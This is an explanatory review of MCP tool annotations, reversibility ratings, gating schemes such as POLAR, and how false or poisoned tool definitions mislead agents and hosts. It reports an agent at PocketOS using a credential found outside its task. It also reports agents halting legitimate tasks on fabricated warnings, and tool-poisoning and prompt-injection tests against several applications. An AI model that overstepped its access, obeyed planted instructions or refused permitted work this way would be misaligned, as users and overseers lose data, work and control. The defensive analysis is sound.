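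The March 2026 post presents confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations. In its example, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent chooses `delete_file`, and the client lists the files it is about to delete and asks for confirmation. `destructiveHint` triggers the prompt, but the list of files has to come from the call's arguments. A client that showed only the tool's name would give the user much less to judge by. At the time, according to Model Context Protocol, no client displayed annotations in its approval prompts, so a user approving `update_contacts` would not have seen that its author considered it destructive.

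Annotations can also feed a policy engine, a program that checks each call against an organisation's rules. One rule might require approval for every destructive tool, and another might block open-world tools once the agent has read private data. Hungerford and colleagues argue that such hints don't have to be perfectly trustworthy if the engine compares them with other signals. Comparing the label with the tool's name works for a tool labelled read-only but named `delete_user`, because the two conflict, but it works less well for an ambiguous name such as `sync_contacts`, where the label may be the only evidence the engine has.

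The labels are more useful to an organisation that runs both the server and the host. The maintainers say a company can reasonably base policy on labels from its internal servers, while labels from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". They describe such policies as an opportunity more than a common feature of existing clients.

A server can also act on its own labels, so the host doesn't have to decide whether to trust them. The Kubernetes server, for example, can hide tools from the host. When Nuri tested it with three groups of tools switched on, it offered 23 tools. One setting hid the six tools labelled destructive, leaving 17. A stricter setting left only the 15 read-only tools, so it also hid tools that add things, such as the one that installs an application. An agent can't call hidden tools by mistake. According to the maintainers, about 17% of users switch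 on a similar read-only mode in GitHub's server.

Even when every label is accurate, hiding tools doesn't stop an agent from deleting things by another route. One of the Kubernetes server's read-only tools returns the configuration file that holds the user's login credentials. An agent that can also run shell commands could use those credentials to change the cluster with Kubernetes's ordinary command-line program. The agent at PocketOS also used a credential that it had found outside its task. Nuri recommends leaving out the group of tools that exposes the configuration file and giving the server credentials that permit only what the agent should do.

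### What they can't do

The maintainers also say that annotations can be wrong and don't enforce anything. A server can declare `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes files, and the protocol won't stop the deletion. For firms that need a guarantee, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach.

A sandbox on the agent's computer protects local files, but it can't protect a remote database that the agent has permission to change. In the contacts example, the agent's access to the database is legitimate and the problem is the filter. A limit on the database account, or a server that rejects an empty filter, would prevent the loss even if the tool were mislabelled.

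Annotations also don't help a model resist prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. A label on one tool can't describe the risk that arises when an agent combines several. The post's example is `search_emails`, which may be harmless alone but can become part of a data theft if another tool lets the agent send what it finds to an attacker.

MCP users disagree about how much the labels matter. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as an obstacle and rely on sandboxing, while businesses want more labels than the current four.

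### What four yes-or-no answers leave out

Each label applies to a whole tool, although the damage usually depends on the particular call. The host gets the labels with the list of tools, before the model has written any arguments. The July revision requires the server to state how long a host may reuse the list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The same labels therefore cover every call the model makes in that time, whatever the arguments.

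This is a serious limitation for `execute_sql`, which runs whatever database command the model writes. Because a command can delete a table, the tool's author must set `readOnlyHint` to false and leave `destructiveHint` at true. A host that follows the labels will ask the user before every query, including one that only counts rows.

Nuri recommends splitting a tool if an argument determines whether it reads or writes. For example, a `manage_contacts` tool with an `action` parameter could become `find_contacts` and `delete_contacts`. The host could then search without asking the user and ask only before deleting. This is good advice when the arguments fall into clear groups, but it is harder to follow for SQL, where the same text field can hold either kind of command. A developer could offer a separate tool for queries, but the read-only label would be accurate only if the database itself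 blocked changes made through that tool.

Splitting doesn't help if one operation both reads and deletes. For example, a tool named `get_next_message` might return the oldest message in a queue and remove it. The name suggests a harmless read, so `destructiveHint: true` would be a useful warning. But the label wouldn't show whether the queue keeps a copy, or whether the agent could put the message back if it failed to process it.

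The labels don't record that kind of information. Azure Key Vault's "delete" and "purge" would both need the destructive label, because neither is additive, and a host relying on the labels would show the same warning for each. The declaration of reversibility that Cartagena and Teixeira proposed would distinguish the two, but a single yes-or-no field would be crude when recovery depends on a setting in the vault, a time limit or someone else's permission.

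The labels also leave out how many records a call affects. `update_contacts` has the same destructive label whether it changes one contact or all 12,000. A fixed label can't give this number, because it depends on the filter and on what the database contains at that moment. The server could calculate it only after receiving the arguments.

### Proposals for new annotations

A change to MCP starts as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). When Hungerford and colleagues wrote their post in March 2026, five open SEPs proposed new annotations or closely related changes.

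Several of the proposals deal mainly with secrets and untrusted content. SEP-1913, by contributors from GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for sensitive data and untrusted output. Two smaller proposals are called `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. These proposals could help a host notice that an agent has read private data and is about to send it elsewhere, but they would not warn anyone that an update is about to overwrite 12,000 values.

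SEP-1862 (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) comes closest to addressing the problem of arguments. It proposes a request named `tools/resolve`, which would let a client get information about a particular call before making it. (The account belongs to Sam Morrow of GitHub, who helped write the March post.) In one of its examples, a tool that reads code repositories needs a broader permission for private ones than for public ones. Because the server can attach only one requirement to the tool, it has to ask for the broader permission even if the user only wants public data.

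For `execute_sql`, a preflight request could remove many unnecessary prompts. The host would send the query, the server would report that it only reads data, and the call could go ahead. The benefit for `update_contacts` is less certain, because a reply that used only the existing four labels would be the same for one contact as for 12,000. To warn about the empty filter, the server would also have to report how many records match. The host would still have to trust the answer, and the data could change before the real call, as it can after a dry run.

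SEP-1984 is a broader proposal for annotations that support governance and the user interface. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, wrote of an early draft that he couldn't see how the new labels would change a client's behaviour. The March post turns his objection into a test for all proposals. It also raises the questions of whether a label is useful without trust and whether its value depends on its being true. If a label must be true to be useful, the maintainers think an access control or another enforced limit should handle the matter.

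By that test, there is a reasonable case for a reversibility label. A host could let an agent delete things that the user can restore and ask only before permanent deletions. But falsely labelling an action reversible would be as dangerous as falsely labelling a tool read-only, so a host should rely on the label only when it trusts the server. The number of affected records is probably better handled by an enforced limit than by a label. If a firm never wants an agent to change more than 100 contacts at once, its server should refuse larger updates.

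The Tool Annotations Interest Group is meant to consider these proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* dates from 20 April 2026 and names Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as facilitators. The group can recommend changes but can't make them. Its open questions include whether annotations should be able to change between calls, and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a richer vocabulary. It is also considering labels on tool results, which would arrive too late to prevent a deletion but could warn a host about untrusted content.

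The charter mentions six proposals on annotations but gives numbers for only four, all of them drafts. In October 2026, Nuri reported that SEP-1913 was still a draft and that none of the proposals had been accepted.

Until that changes, an author can add private fields under `_meta`, a part of the tool definition reserved for extra information. A firm could use such a field to mark which of its tools keep the old values, and program its own host to ask before calling any of the others. The maintainers recommend testing an idea this way before proposing it for everyone. Ordinary hosts will ignore a field they don't recognize, so the marking would protect the firm's data only from agents running in its own host.

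## What servers declare, and how outside ratings differ

A host can use MCP's labels only if servers send them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) counted the labels on 98,291 tools. The researchers started from the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, as it stood on 27 July 2026. It listed 18,688 servers, of which 9,234 had an address that the researchers could query over the internet. When asked for their lists of tools, just over half of these (4,838) returned at least one tool, and nearly all the others failed to connect.

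### Most of the labels come from one publisher

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four labels | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No label | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| `destructiveHint` present on a tool not labelled read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

One publisher, listed as `io.github.pipeworx-io`, accounts for 1,274 of the servers and 45% of the tools. All of its tools carry all four labels, and the census figures imply that about 80% are labeled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. This combination comes from a template, so some 35,000 sets of labels may reflect a single decision, though the combination may be accurate for every one of these tools.

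Other labels may not reflect any decision. Nuri found that MCP's official Go library sends two of the four labels even if the server's author never set them. Just over half of all tools have `destructiveHint` alongside a read-only label, which makes `destructiveHint` meaningless. Trofimov and Novikov therefore draw no conclusions about what server authors intended. Server authors seem to distinguish between tools to some extent, since 76.7% of the servers with several tools and at least one label used more than one combination of labels.

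Servers declare 3.1% of tools destructive, but the share that can destroy data may be much higher. Under MCP's defaults, a host should also treat the 26.0% of tools with no label as possibly destructive, which brings the total to at least 29%.

Servers declare another 9.8% of tools non-destructive without labelling them read-only. These tools outnumber those declared destructive by about three to one, and they matter more for safety because a wrong label here can remove a warning. A mislabelled `update_contacts` would be in this group.

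### Servers label all their tools or none

The census left out 9,454 servers that run on the user's own machine, because querying them would have meant running their code. Afsar (2026) ran such code for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*. He drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 distributed through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. Only 195 started and completed MCP's opening exchange. Another 53 needed credentials, two packages were unavailable, and the remaining 150 failed to start properly.

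The working servers offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no label. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. This is consistent with the variety that Trofimov and Novikov found, because a server can label every tool and still give the tools different values. Afsar doesn't rule out partly labelled servers, and an earlier run of the study found four.

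The 58.8% is less precise than a figure from 2,766 independently labelled tools would be, because the all-or-none pattern means the sample contains only 194 independent choices about labelling. The largest server offered 300 tools, so its choice alone could move the figure by about 11 percentage points.

The comparable figures for unlabelled tools are 58.8% and the census's 47.2%, which excludes the dominant publisher. The remaining gap could have several causes. One study covers hosted servers and the other local ones from a single package collection, the samples are about four weeks apart in a fast-growing registry, and a few large servers strongly affect the percentages. Neither paper's data can separate these causes.

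Afsar also ran the same program on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, where 41.5% of tools had no label. He rightly warns against using this lower figure for the whole registry. But if people mostly install popular servers, it may be closer to what an agent encounters.

Neither study weighted its tools by use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, did this for a related question. He used an automated classifier to sort 177,436 MCP tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, and estimated use from downloads. Tools that change something rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. His categories don't separate creating from deleting, but the increase suggests that a growing share of use involves tools for which `destructiveHint` is meaningful.

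Neither study checked whether the labels it counted were true. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, and Afsar called none that could have side effects.

### Five classes of reversibility

A third party can also rate a server's tools. Waghmare and Sufi propose Reversibility Classes, which sort tool calls by what it would take to undo them, and publish a registry of ratings for 536 tools on 20 servers.

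| Class | What undoing the call would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, which the caller may do and which no outsider has seen change | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
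| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort without a clear limit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work, for example after a disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act without authorization |

R2 is close to the class of actions for which Zhai and colleagues require an acceptable follow-up instead of an exact inverse. All five classes describe calls that succeed as requested, and a call's class depends on who makes it.

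Unlike MCP's labels, a class can change with the arguments. Each tool's base class reflects the broadest effect the tool can have. Rules can lower the class for particular arguments, and the first matching rule applies. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the base class stands. A tool that has neither a registry entry nor labels from a trusted server gets R4.

Suppose a firm gives `execute_sql` the base class R4 and writes one rule, which lowers the class to R0 if the query only reads named columns from one ordinary table and calls no functions. The agent first sends `SELECT status FROM contacts WHERE id = 4711`. The rule matches, so the call is R0. The agent then sends `UPDATE contacts SET status = 'inactive'`. The rule doesn't match, so this call to the same tool is R4.

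The rule describes what is safe instead of listing dangerous words. A rule that lowered the class of every query without the word DELETE would have lowered the update's class too. The condition about functions excludes SELECT queries that do more than read.

The firm could also lower the update's class to R1 by saving the old values first. It would have to declare what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy. The classifier doesn't make the copy, and if nothing confirms before the call that the copy exists, the class goes back to R4. A saved copy also can't justify a lower class for other programs that the change triggers, such as the mailing system that sends farewell messages to inactive contacts.

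The classifier receives only the arguments, so it can't count the contacts a filter will match. A rule could require a filter that names one contact, which would leave an update with an empty filter at R4.

The code assigned the expected class in all 738 test cases. This shows that the code follows its rules, but the researchers derived the expected classes from those same rules, so the tests don't show whether the rules are right.

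### Labels, registry and reviewer disagree

Waghmare and Sufi compared their registry with the servers' own labels. To do so, they translated the labels into classes:

- A read-only tool became R0.
- An open-world tool that can make changes became R4.
- A closed-world tool that can make changes became R3 if it was destructive and R1 if it wasn't.

MCP's defaults filled in missing labels. No combination of labels gave R2, because MCP has no label for an action that someone can make up for at a cost.

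The researchers found comparable labels for 481 tools. The two ratings agreed on 363 and differed on 118. The label was the higher, more cautious class for 85 of those 118 tools and the lower one for 33.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the labels were translated into ratings, and a different translation would have given a different total. In 81 of the 85 cases where the labels gave the more cautious rating, that rating was R4, which results only from the open-world rule. The cases where the registry gave the more cautious rating include ten tools that were labeled read-only but rated irreversible by the registry. These ten deserve checking first, because a host that trusted the label would run them without asking.

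If a host prompts the user before any call rated R2 or higher, 61 of the 118 differences would change whether the prompt appears. The labels would add a prompt for 41 tools and remove the prompt for 20.

The 118 differences don't show that 118 labels are wrong, because the registry consists of drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and their own tests found a problem with one of them. The registry rates `git_commit`, which records changes in Git, as R1 because a command called a soft reset undoes the commit. This worked for ordinary commits. During an unfinished merge, the command restored the branch and the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had made a later commit, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

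A second comparison used a human reviewer, Sufi, one of the paper's two authors. His ratings matched the registry's for only 75 of 148 tools (50.7%). He put 67 tools in a higher class than the registry did and six in a lower one.

This figure doesn't measure accuracy either. The two sets of ratings are not independent, because Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, and these were the hardest to agree on. The review matched the registry on 28 of 34 tools rated R0 and 30 of 34 rated R4, but on only one of 31 rated R1. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match rate to about 74%.

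The low match for R1 is understandable because a tool definition rarely shows whether the conditions for exact restoration hold. Two careful raters can make different assumptions about them and choose different classes.

Notifications cause a similar problem. The specification gives R4 to a call whose purpose is to send something to outsiders. If a notification is only a side effect, the class depends on whether someone can restore the changed data. In the contacts example, one rater might treat the farewell messages as a side effect and consider only whether the database can be restored, while another might count the 12,000 messages as irreversible.

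### More attacks caught, but no fewer prompts

One argument for finer classes is that a host could ask less often by letting easily undone changes through. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They checked where each policy would have paused the agent, without rerunning it.

Their policy includes a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The table covers 1,209 ordinary runs and 29 runs in which a planted instruction succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible.

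| Policy | Attacks paused, out of 29 | Prompts in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The classes led to about 1.6 prompts per ordinary run, about the same as the simple rule of asking before every write. Their advantage against attacks came entirely from treating web visits as a way to leak data, and it disappeared when the researchers turned that off.

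We can't infer much about accidental data loss from this result, because the 29 cases are attacks. The researchers also had to assign classes to the 106 benchmark functions, so the test didn't use the ratings of the 536 tools in the registry. A prompt prevents harm only if the person refuses the call, and a replay can't show whether they would.

Saving a copy before a change removed only one prompt in the ordinary runs, although it should be the best way to reduce prompts because it can make a risky edit restorable. The simulation allowed it only for additions to private files, and a firm that saved database values before updates might remove more prompts.

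### POLAR: looking for a way back before acting

A class summarizes a judgement about recovery but need not list the recovery steps. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for those steps before each change and blocks the call if it finds no acceptable sequence of calls that would undo the change.

POLAR relies on relations that a person writes by hand for each tool. Each relation has a confidence *w* between 0 and 1, and the gate uses it to score how recoverable the call is:

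| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the call exactly | None among the airline tools | *w* |
| The same tool can reverse the call while a condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call makes up for it at a cost | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
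| The call reaches someone outside | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

For each proposed change, the gate looks up the relations and checks their conditions against the current data. An undo sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. For example, a relation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and passes, but with a loss of 0.2 it scores 0.76 and the gate blocks the call.

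The sequence is only a plausible plan, because the gate doesn't carry out the undo steps or simulate the state after the change. Its quality depends on whoever wrote the relations. If that person forgets that a tool sends an email and records only how to reverse its database change, the gate may approve the call.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in three settings, planning 150 runs for each combination. They measured task reward, the benchmark's score for doing the task correctly. They compared POLAR against using no gate and against using a critic, a second model that judges each proposed change.

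| Setting | Models that scored higher with POLAR than with no gate | Models that scored higher with POLAR than with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The gains were mostly in weaker models. Qwen3-8B's airline score rose from 0.351 to 0.462, while the stronger Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 0.660 to 0.541. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score dropped from 0.455 to 0.213.

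The comparison with the critic doesn't show whether searching for undo steps is a better way to judge reversibility than asking a model. The critic is adapted from InferAct, a method for reasoning about what the user intended. The paper's appendix includes a prompt for a model to answer with one word, REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE, but the results in the table didn't come from that prompt.

It is also unclear whether the search itself helped. One variant allowed only exact reversals. The airline has no tools for exact reversals, so this variant blocked nearly every change. It still raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same series of tests. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may simply do better when it can make almost none.

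The retail losses probably occurred because POLAR blocked legitimate customer requests. It most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because they have effects outside the shop's database. EffectWorld also counts refunds and cancellations as irreversible, but it lets the agent proceed once the user confirms. POLAR has a version that asks for consent, but Kang and colleagues withheld its comparative results because their archived records conflicted with the figures they had first submitted.

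A correct plan for undoing a call can also fail when the agent uses it. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that pays an invoice and gets no reply. If the payment never went through, requesting a refund to be safe is a mistake. In another of their examples, the agent withdraws an offer, but the supplier has already acted on it. MCP's labels have no field that would help in either case.

### Is an email to a customer reversible?

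Some of the disagreement about reversibility concerns definitions more than facts. Six schemes would treat an email to a customer as follows:

- Under MCP's labels, the tool can count as non-destructive.
- *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls external communication "hard to reverse" and puts it seventh on a scale of twelve.
- Waghmare and Sufi give it R4, even if someone can delete the stored message.
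- POLAR scores it 0.
- *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of approval in MCP servers and hosts, counts it as destructive, along with payments and tools that run arbitrary commands.
- Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses it as the example of an irreversible action.

A host that combined these ratings without converting them to a common scale could warn before sending an email through one server but send the same email through another without warning. The order of the classes can also mislead, because the financial scale grades actions by their consequences as well as their reversibility. It ranks bounded transactions, such as a trade within a cancellation window, above external communication even though it calls them "partially reversible".

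The share of operations rated irreversible depends as much on what is counted as on how irreversibility is defined. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21.5% of tools are R4. Both figures could be right, because the first covers calls that agents made and the second covers tools they could have used. Software work dominates Anthropic's sample, and a long series of file edits adds many calls that are easy to undo. Claude also had to judge each call from limited context, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions were simulated.

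Even within one scheme, a class can include actions that call for different responses. Waghmare and Sufi point out that R3 covers both actions that need a person's help to reverse and all changes to access rights. A host might check that an administrator is available to restore the data before the first kind of action, and check whether the agent should be changing access at all before the second.

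## When a tool's own label is wrong

A server can supply false information about its own tool. The error may be in an annotation or in the description beside it, and neither the model nor the host normally has access to the code that would reveal it. The cause can be an honest mistake, a label too coarse for what the tool does, a change made after the user approved the tool, or a lie. A remedy for one cause often does nothing about the others. For example, refusing servers from strangers doesn't protect against a careless description from a well-known company.

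### Honest mistakes

The best evidence concerns descriptions rather than annotations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers and had the language model GPT-4o mini compare the tools' descriptions with their code. Several of the faults it found bear on data loss:

| Fault in the description | Count |
|---|---|
| Gives a parameter the wrong meaning | 3,449 |
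| Leaves the limits of the tool unclear | 1,137 |
| Omits something the tool does | 931 |
| Omits side effects | 773 |
| Mentions behaviour that doesn't exist | 572 |
| Contradicts what the tool does | 72 |

The paper treats these counts as servers in some places and as tools or cases in others, so percentages based on them would be unreliable. The most common fault in the table would matter for `update_contacts`. If the definition described an empty filter as selecting nothing, but the code treated it as "no restriction", an agent that had read the definition carefully would make the disastrous call more confidently than one that hadn't.

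Wang and colleagues didn't run any of the tools. Their data also date from 27 March 2025, one day after annotations entered MCP, so the study can't show how accurate annotations are.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python MCP servers. The study's program found a mismatch between description and code in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. The most common mismatch was a description that claimed more than the tool could do (35.4%), which often just makes the task fail. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of mismatches, or about 470 tools. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Shi and colleagues suspect that some developers don't know where MCP's Python library gets the description. If the developer doesn't supply one, the library uses the documentation comment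 in the code, and if that is missing too, the model gets no description.

One tool in the sample submits orders to an exchange. Its description mentions a confirmation prompt that requires the user's explicit approval, but the code submits the order without one. The developer may have expected the host to show the prompt. A host that relied on the description might omit its own prompt, and the order would then be submitted without the user's approval.

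Other mistakes make a tool look more dangerous than it is. In *Quick Fix*, Taylor describes a server whose tools only fetched articles from dev.to. ChatGPT's developer mode showed them as tools that write data until he added the missing labels.

### Labels too coarse for the tool

BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has an MCP tool named `execute_sql`. The examples in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* include deleting rows, a table and an entire dataset. As with Spanner's tool of the same name, one destructive label has to cover both these operations and harmless queries.

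A coarse label becomes false when its author considers only the typical call. In Shi and colleagues' sample, a tool named `query_data` had the description "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database." The code runs any SQL command and saves the result, so a call could also erase the salaries.

Even an accurate label can mislead if the host calls a different tool from the one it describes. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that when two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor called whichever came first in its list, regardless of which one the model had chosen. Wang and colleagues found repeated tool names in about 73% of their collection, so such clashes could be common. If one server's `sync` only reads and another's overwrites, a host could check the label of the harmless tool and then run the one that overwrites.

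### Definitions that change after approval

A user who approves a tool has seen only its current definition, and the server can change the tool later, even without hostile intent. Suppose an update makes `search_contacts` merge any duplicates it finds. The host can notice if the author also changes the read-only label, but if only the code changes, the definition the user approved stays the same and is now false.

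A hostile server can exploit the same gap, in what security researchers call a "rug pull". *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) describes tool definitions with a hidden part that activates only after a period of use, and calls them a structural risk for Claude Desktop. A user who tried such a tool a few times before approving it would see nothing wrong. The paper explains how the risk arises but doesn't show how often anyone exploits it.

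### Lies and poisoned definitions

A server's developer can deliberately label a deletion tool read-only, but a false label alone doesn't prove that the developer lied. The order tool could be an attempt to deceive or an unfinished feature, and its code would look the same either way.

Researchers have more closely studied a related attack, tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's definition. Unlike a false read-only label, which misleads the host, these instructions mislead the model and can also affect how it uses other tools.

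In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven applications against four types of poisoned definition (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). "Partial" means the attack ran, but with warnings or limits.

| Application | Reading private files | Logging the user's activity | Creating a deceptive link | Running a remote script |
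|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

These results are a poor basis for ranking the applications. Cursor used its default selection of models, while several of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues attribute the four safe results for remote scripts to refusals by the model. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the attack didn't work.

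Five of the seven applications accepted tool definitions without checking them for suspicious content, and the other two checked them only partly. This is the most relevant finding for false labels, but none of the attacks deleted data or used a false read-only label, and the tested versions are now almost a year old.

A newer model won't necessarily notice that a tool has supplied false information. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), experimenters gave Claude Opus 5 an artificial assignment task and introduced a false code. The model used the code in 14 of 24 trials when it arrived as a tool result, but in none of the 22 trials that could be counted when an earlier assistant message had asserted it. The experiment tested tool results, not tool definitions, so it is only indirect evidence that models would believe a false tool description.

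### What a skipped prompt can cost

A false read-only label can remove a question that the user needed to see, whereas a false `destructiveHint: true` usually adds one needless question. Shi and colleagues' definition of a mismatch has the same asymmetry. A tool fails their test if it has a side effect that its description doesn't disclose, but it can still pass that part of the test if its description discloses a side effect that never occurs.

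A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how accurate a read-only label has to be. Suppose a prompt takes 10 seconds and always prevents the damage, while a destructive call that runs without a prompt takes 20 hours (72,000 seconds) to repair. If *p* is the share of calls labelled read-only that destroy something, skipping the prompt saves 10 seconds per call but adds an average of *p* × 72,000 seconds of repair. Skipping it therefore saves time overall only if *p* is below 10/72,000, or 1 in 7,200.

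A host would need to observe about 21,600 independent calls without damage to be 95% confident that a tool meets this standard of fewer than 1 damaging call in 7,200. Even then, the result would not apply if the server's code changed the next day.

Neither description study gives a value for *p*. About 1 in 41 tools in Shi and colleagues' sample had an undeclared side effect, but that is a share of tools, not calls. Many of those side effects destroy nothing, and the study doesn't report how many of the tools carried a read-only label.

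The calculation also assumes that people read every prompt. If a user catches only one harmful call in five, prompts prevent a fifth of the damage, and the threshold rises to 1 in 1,440. The same user might catch more with fewer prompts, because each needless question makes it easier to approve the next one without reading it. The 10 seconds don't include that loss of attention or the delay when nobody is at the keyboard, which could hold up an overnight job until morning.

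The harm from a mistake is just as uncertain. Even if the average loss is 20 hours, one loss could be impossible to repair, and the people who suffer it may not be the ones who saved the 10 seconds. At PocketOS, rental firms and their customers were among those harmed.

### When a false warning stops the work

The claim that a false warning leads to just one extra question holds only if somebody is there to answer it. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested what happens when an agent finds a fabricated warning in a document or record. The experiment used 51 tasks that the agent should have completed despite the warning. One version added an instruction to the system prompt to put caution first and to stop and report any sign of risk. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without the warning but failed with it.

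| Model | Original prompt | Caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the tasks without a warning under either prompt, so the caution-first prompt did not make it generally less capable. GPT-5.4's result is harder to interpret because its success rate without a warning fell from 88% to 71%. GPT-5.4 also judged the answers of all three models, including its own.

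These results weaken the case for treating every false warning as harmless, though less than a reader might conclude from the percentages. Agents given the caution-first prompt were instructed to stop and report to the user, and many of the counted failures may be cases where they did so. A user who is present can resolve such a stop by answering one question, but an unattended job would stay halted, and an attacker could fabricate warnings to cause this deliberately.

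The warnings were also in the material the agents read, not in the tools' labels. When a host responds to `destructiveHint: true` by asking the user, the decision isn't left to the model. If the model itself acts on the label, a false warning could even lead to data loss. For example, an agent that wrongly believed a backup tool was destructive might skip the backup and go ahead with the update.

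Xiao ran a smaller test of seven tasks in which the agent should have stopped because a document was under a legal hold. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped in all seven when the document had an explicit warning, and in none when the record stated the hold as plain facts. It showed no such difference in a second set of publishing tasks, so this may not be a general weakness. But a tool that overwrites data without an alarming word in its definition presents the same kind of problem.

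Xiao also tried telling the agents to check a warning against an official record before obeying it. On 15 document tasks, Gemini 3 Flash completed 100%, up from 13% under the caution-first prompt, and GPT-5.4 completed 73%, up from 33%. On the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. The method needs a trustworthy record, which the experimenters provided but which usually doesn't exist for a tool's label.

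### Remedies and their limits

Installing only servers from known publishers is an easy way to guard against deliberately false labels. It protects less against mistakes, but these tend to cluster in certain servers. In Shi and colleagues' sample, the 8.27% of servers with three or more mismatched tools accounted for 60.3% of the mismatches. A firm that checks a few of a server's tools therefore learns something about the rest.

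A host can also store the definition that the user approved and ask again if it changes. This would catch a `destructiveHint` that switches from true to false. Huang and colleagues recommend signed definitions that nobody can change without registering the tool again. A signature shows who wrote a definition but not whether it is true, and neither measure detects new code behind an unchanged definition. A user who runs the server locally can stay on one version, but the operator of a hosted server can replace the code at any time. Asking again adds prompts, so a host should show what changed and treat a change that makes the tool look safer as more serious than a corrected typo.

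Outside verification can find mistakes that the server's author missed. In a hand-checked sample of 400 tools, Shi and colleagues' program was right about 96% of the tools it flagged, and it found 97.5% of the mismatches. The 97.5% figure overstates how many it would find in ordinary use, because half of the sample were tools the program had already flagged. It missed mismatches in 5 of the 200 tools it passed. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 among the 15,123 tools it passed in the full collection, and found about 83% of the mismatches. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors.

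Other programs did worse on the sample, though the way it was selected favoured Shi and colleagues' own program. The best of four general security scanners flagged 50 of the 197 mismatched tools. Shi and colleagues' rebuilt version of the method in *Don’t believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) flagged 90. False alarms are also a problem. According to *Rethinking MCP Security*, 96.89% of the servers that could be tested were flagged by at least one of eight scanners, but on average only 45.53% of a scanner's warnings were correct.

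Programs that only read code can also overlook a tool entirely. In an audit of 40 code repositories, the program used in *When Neither Side Confirms* flagged 54 of 319 destructive tools. Many of the others were hard to find because a framework or a table generated their definitions. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Reading the code identified both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, while running the servers in a sandbox identified all seven. However, a test run can miss behaviour that starts after the test ends.

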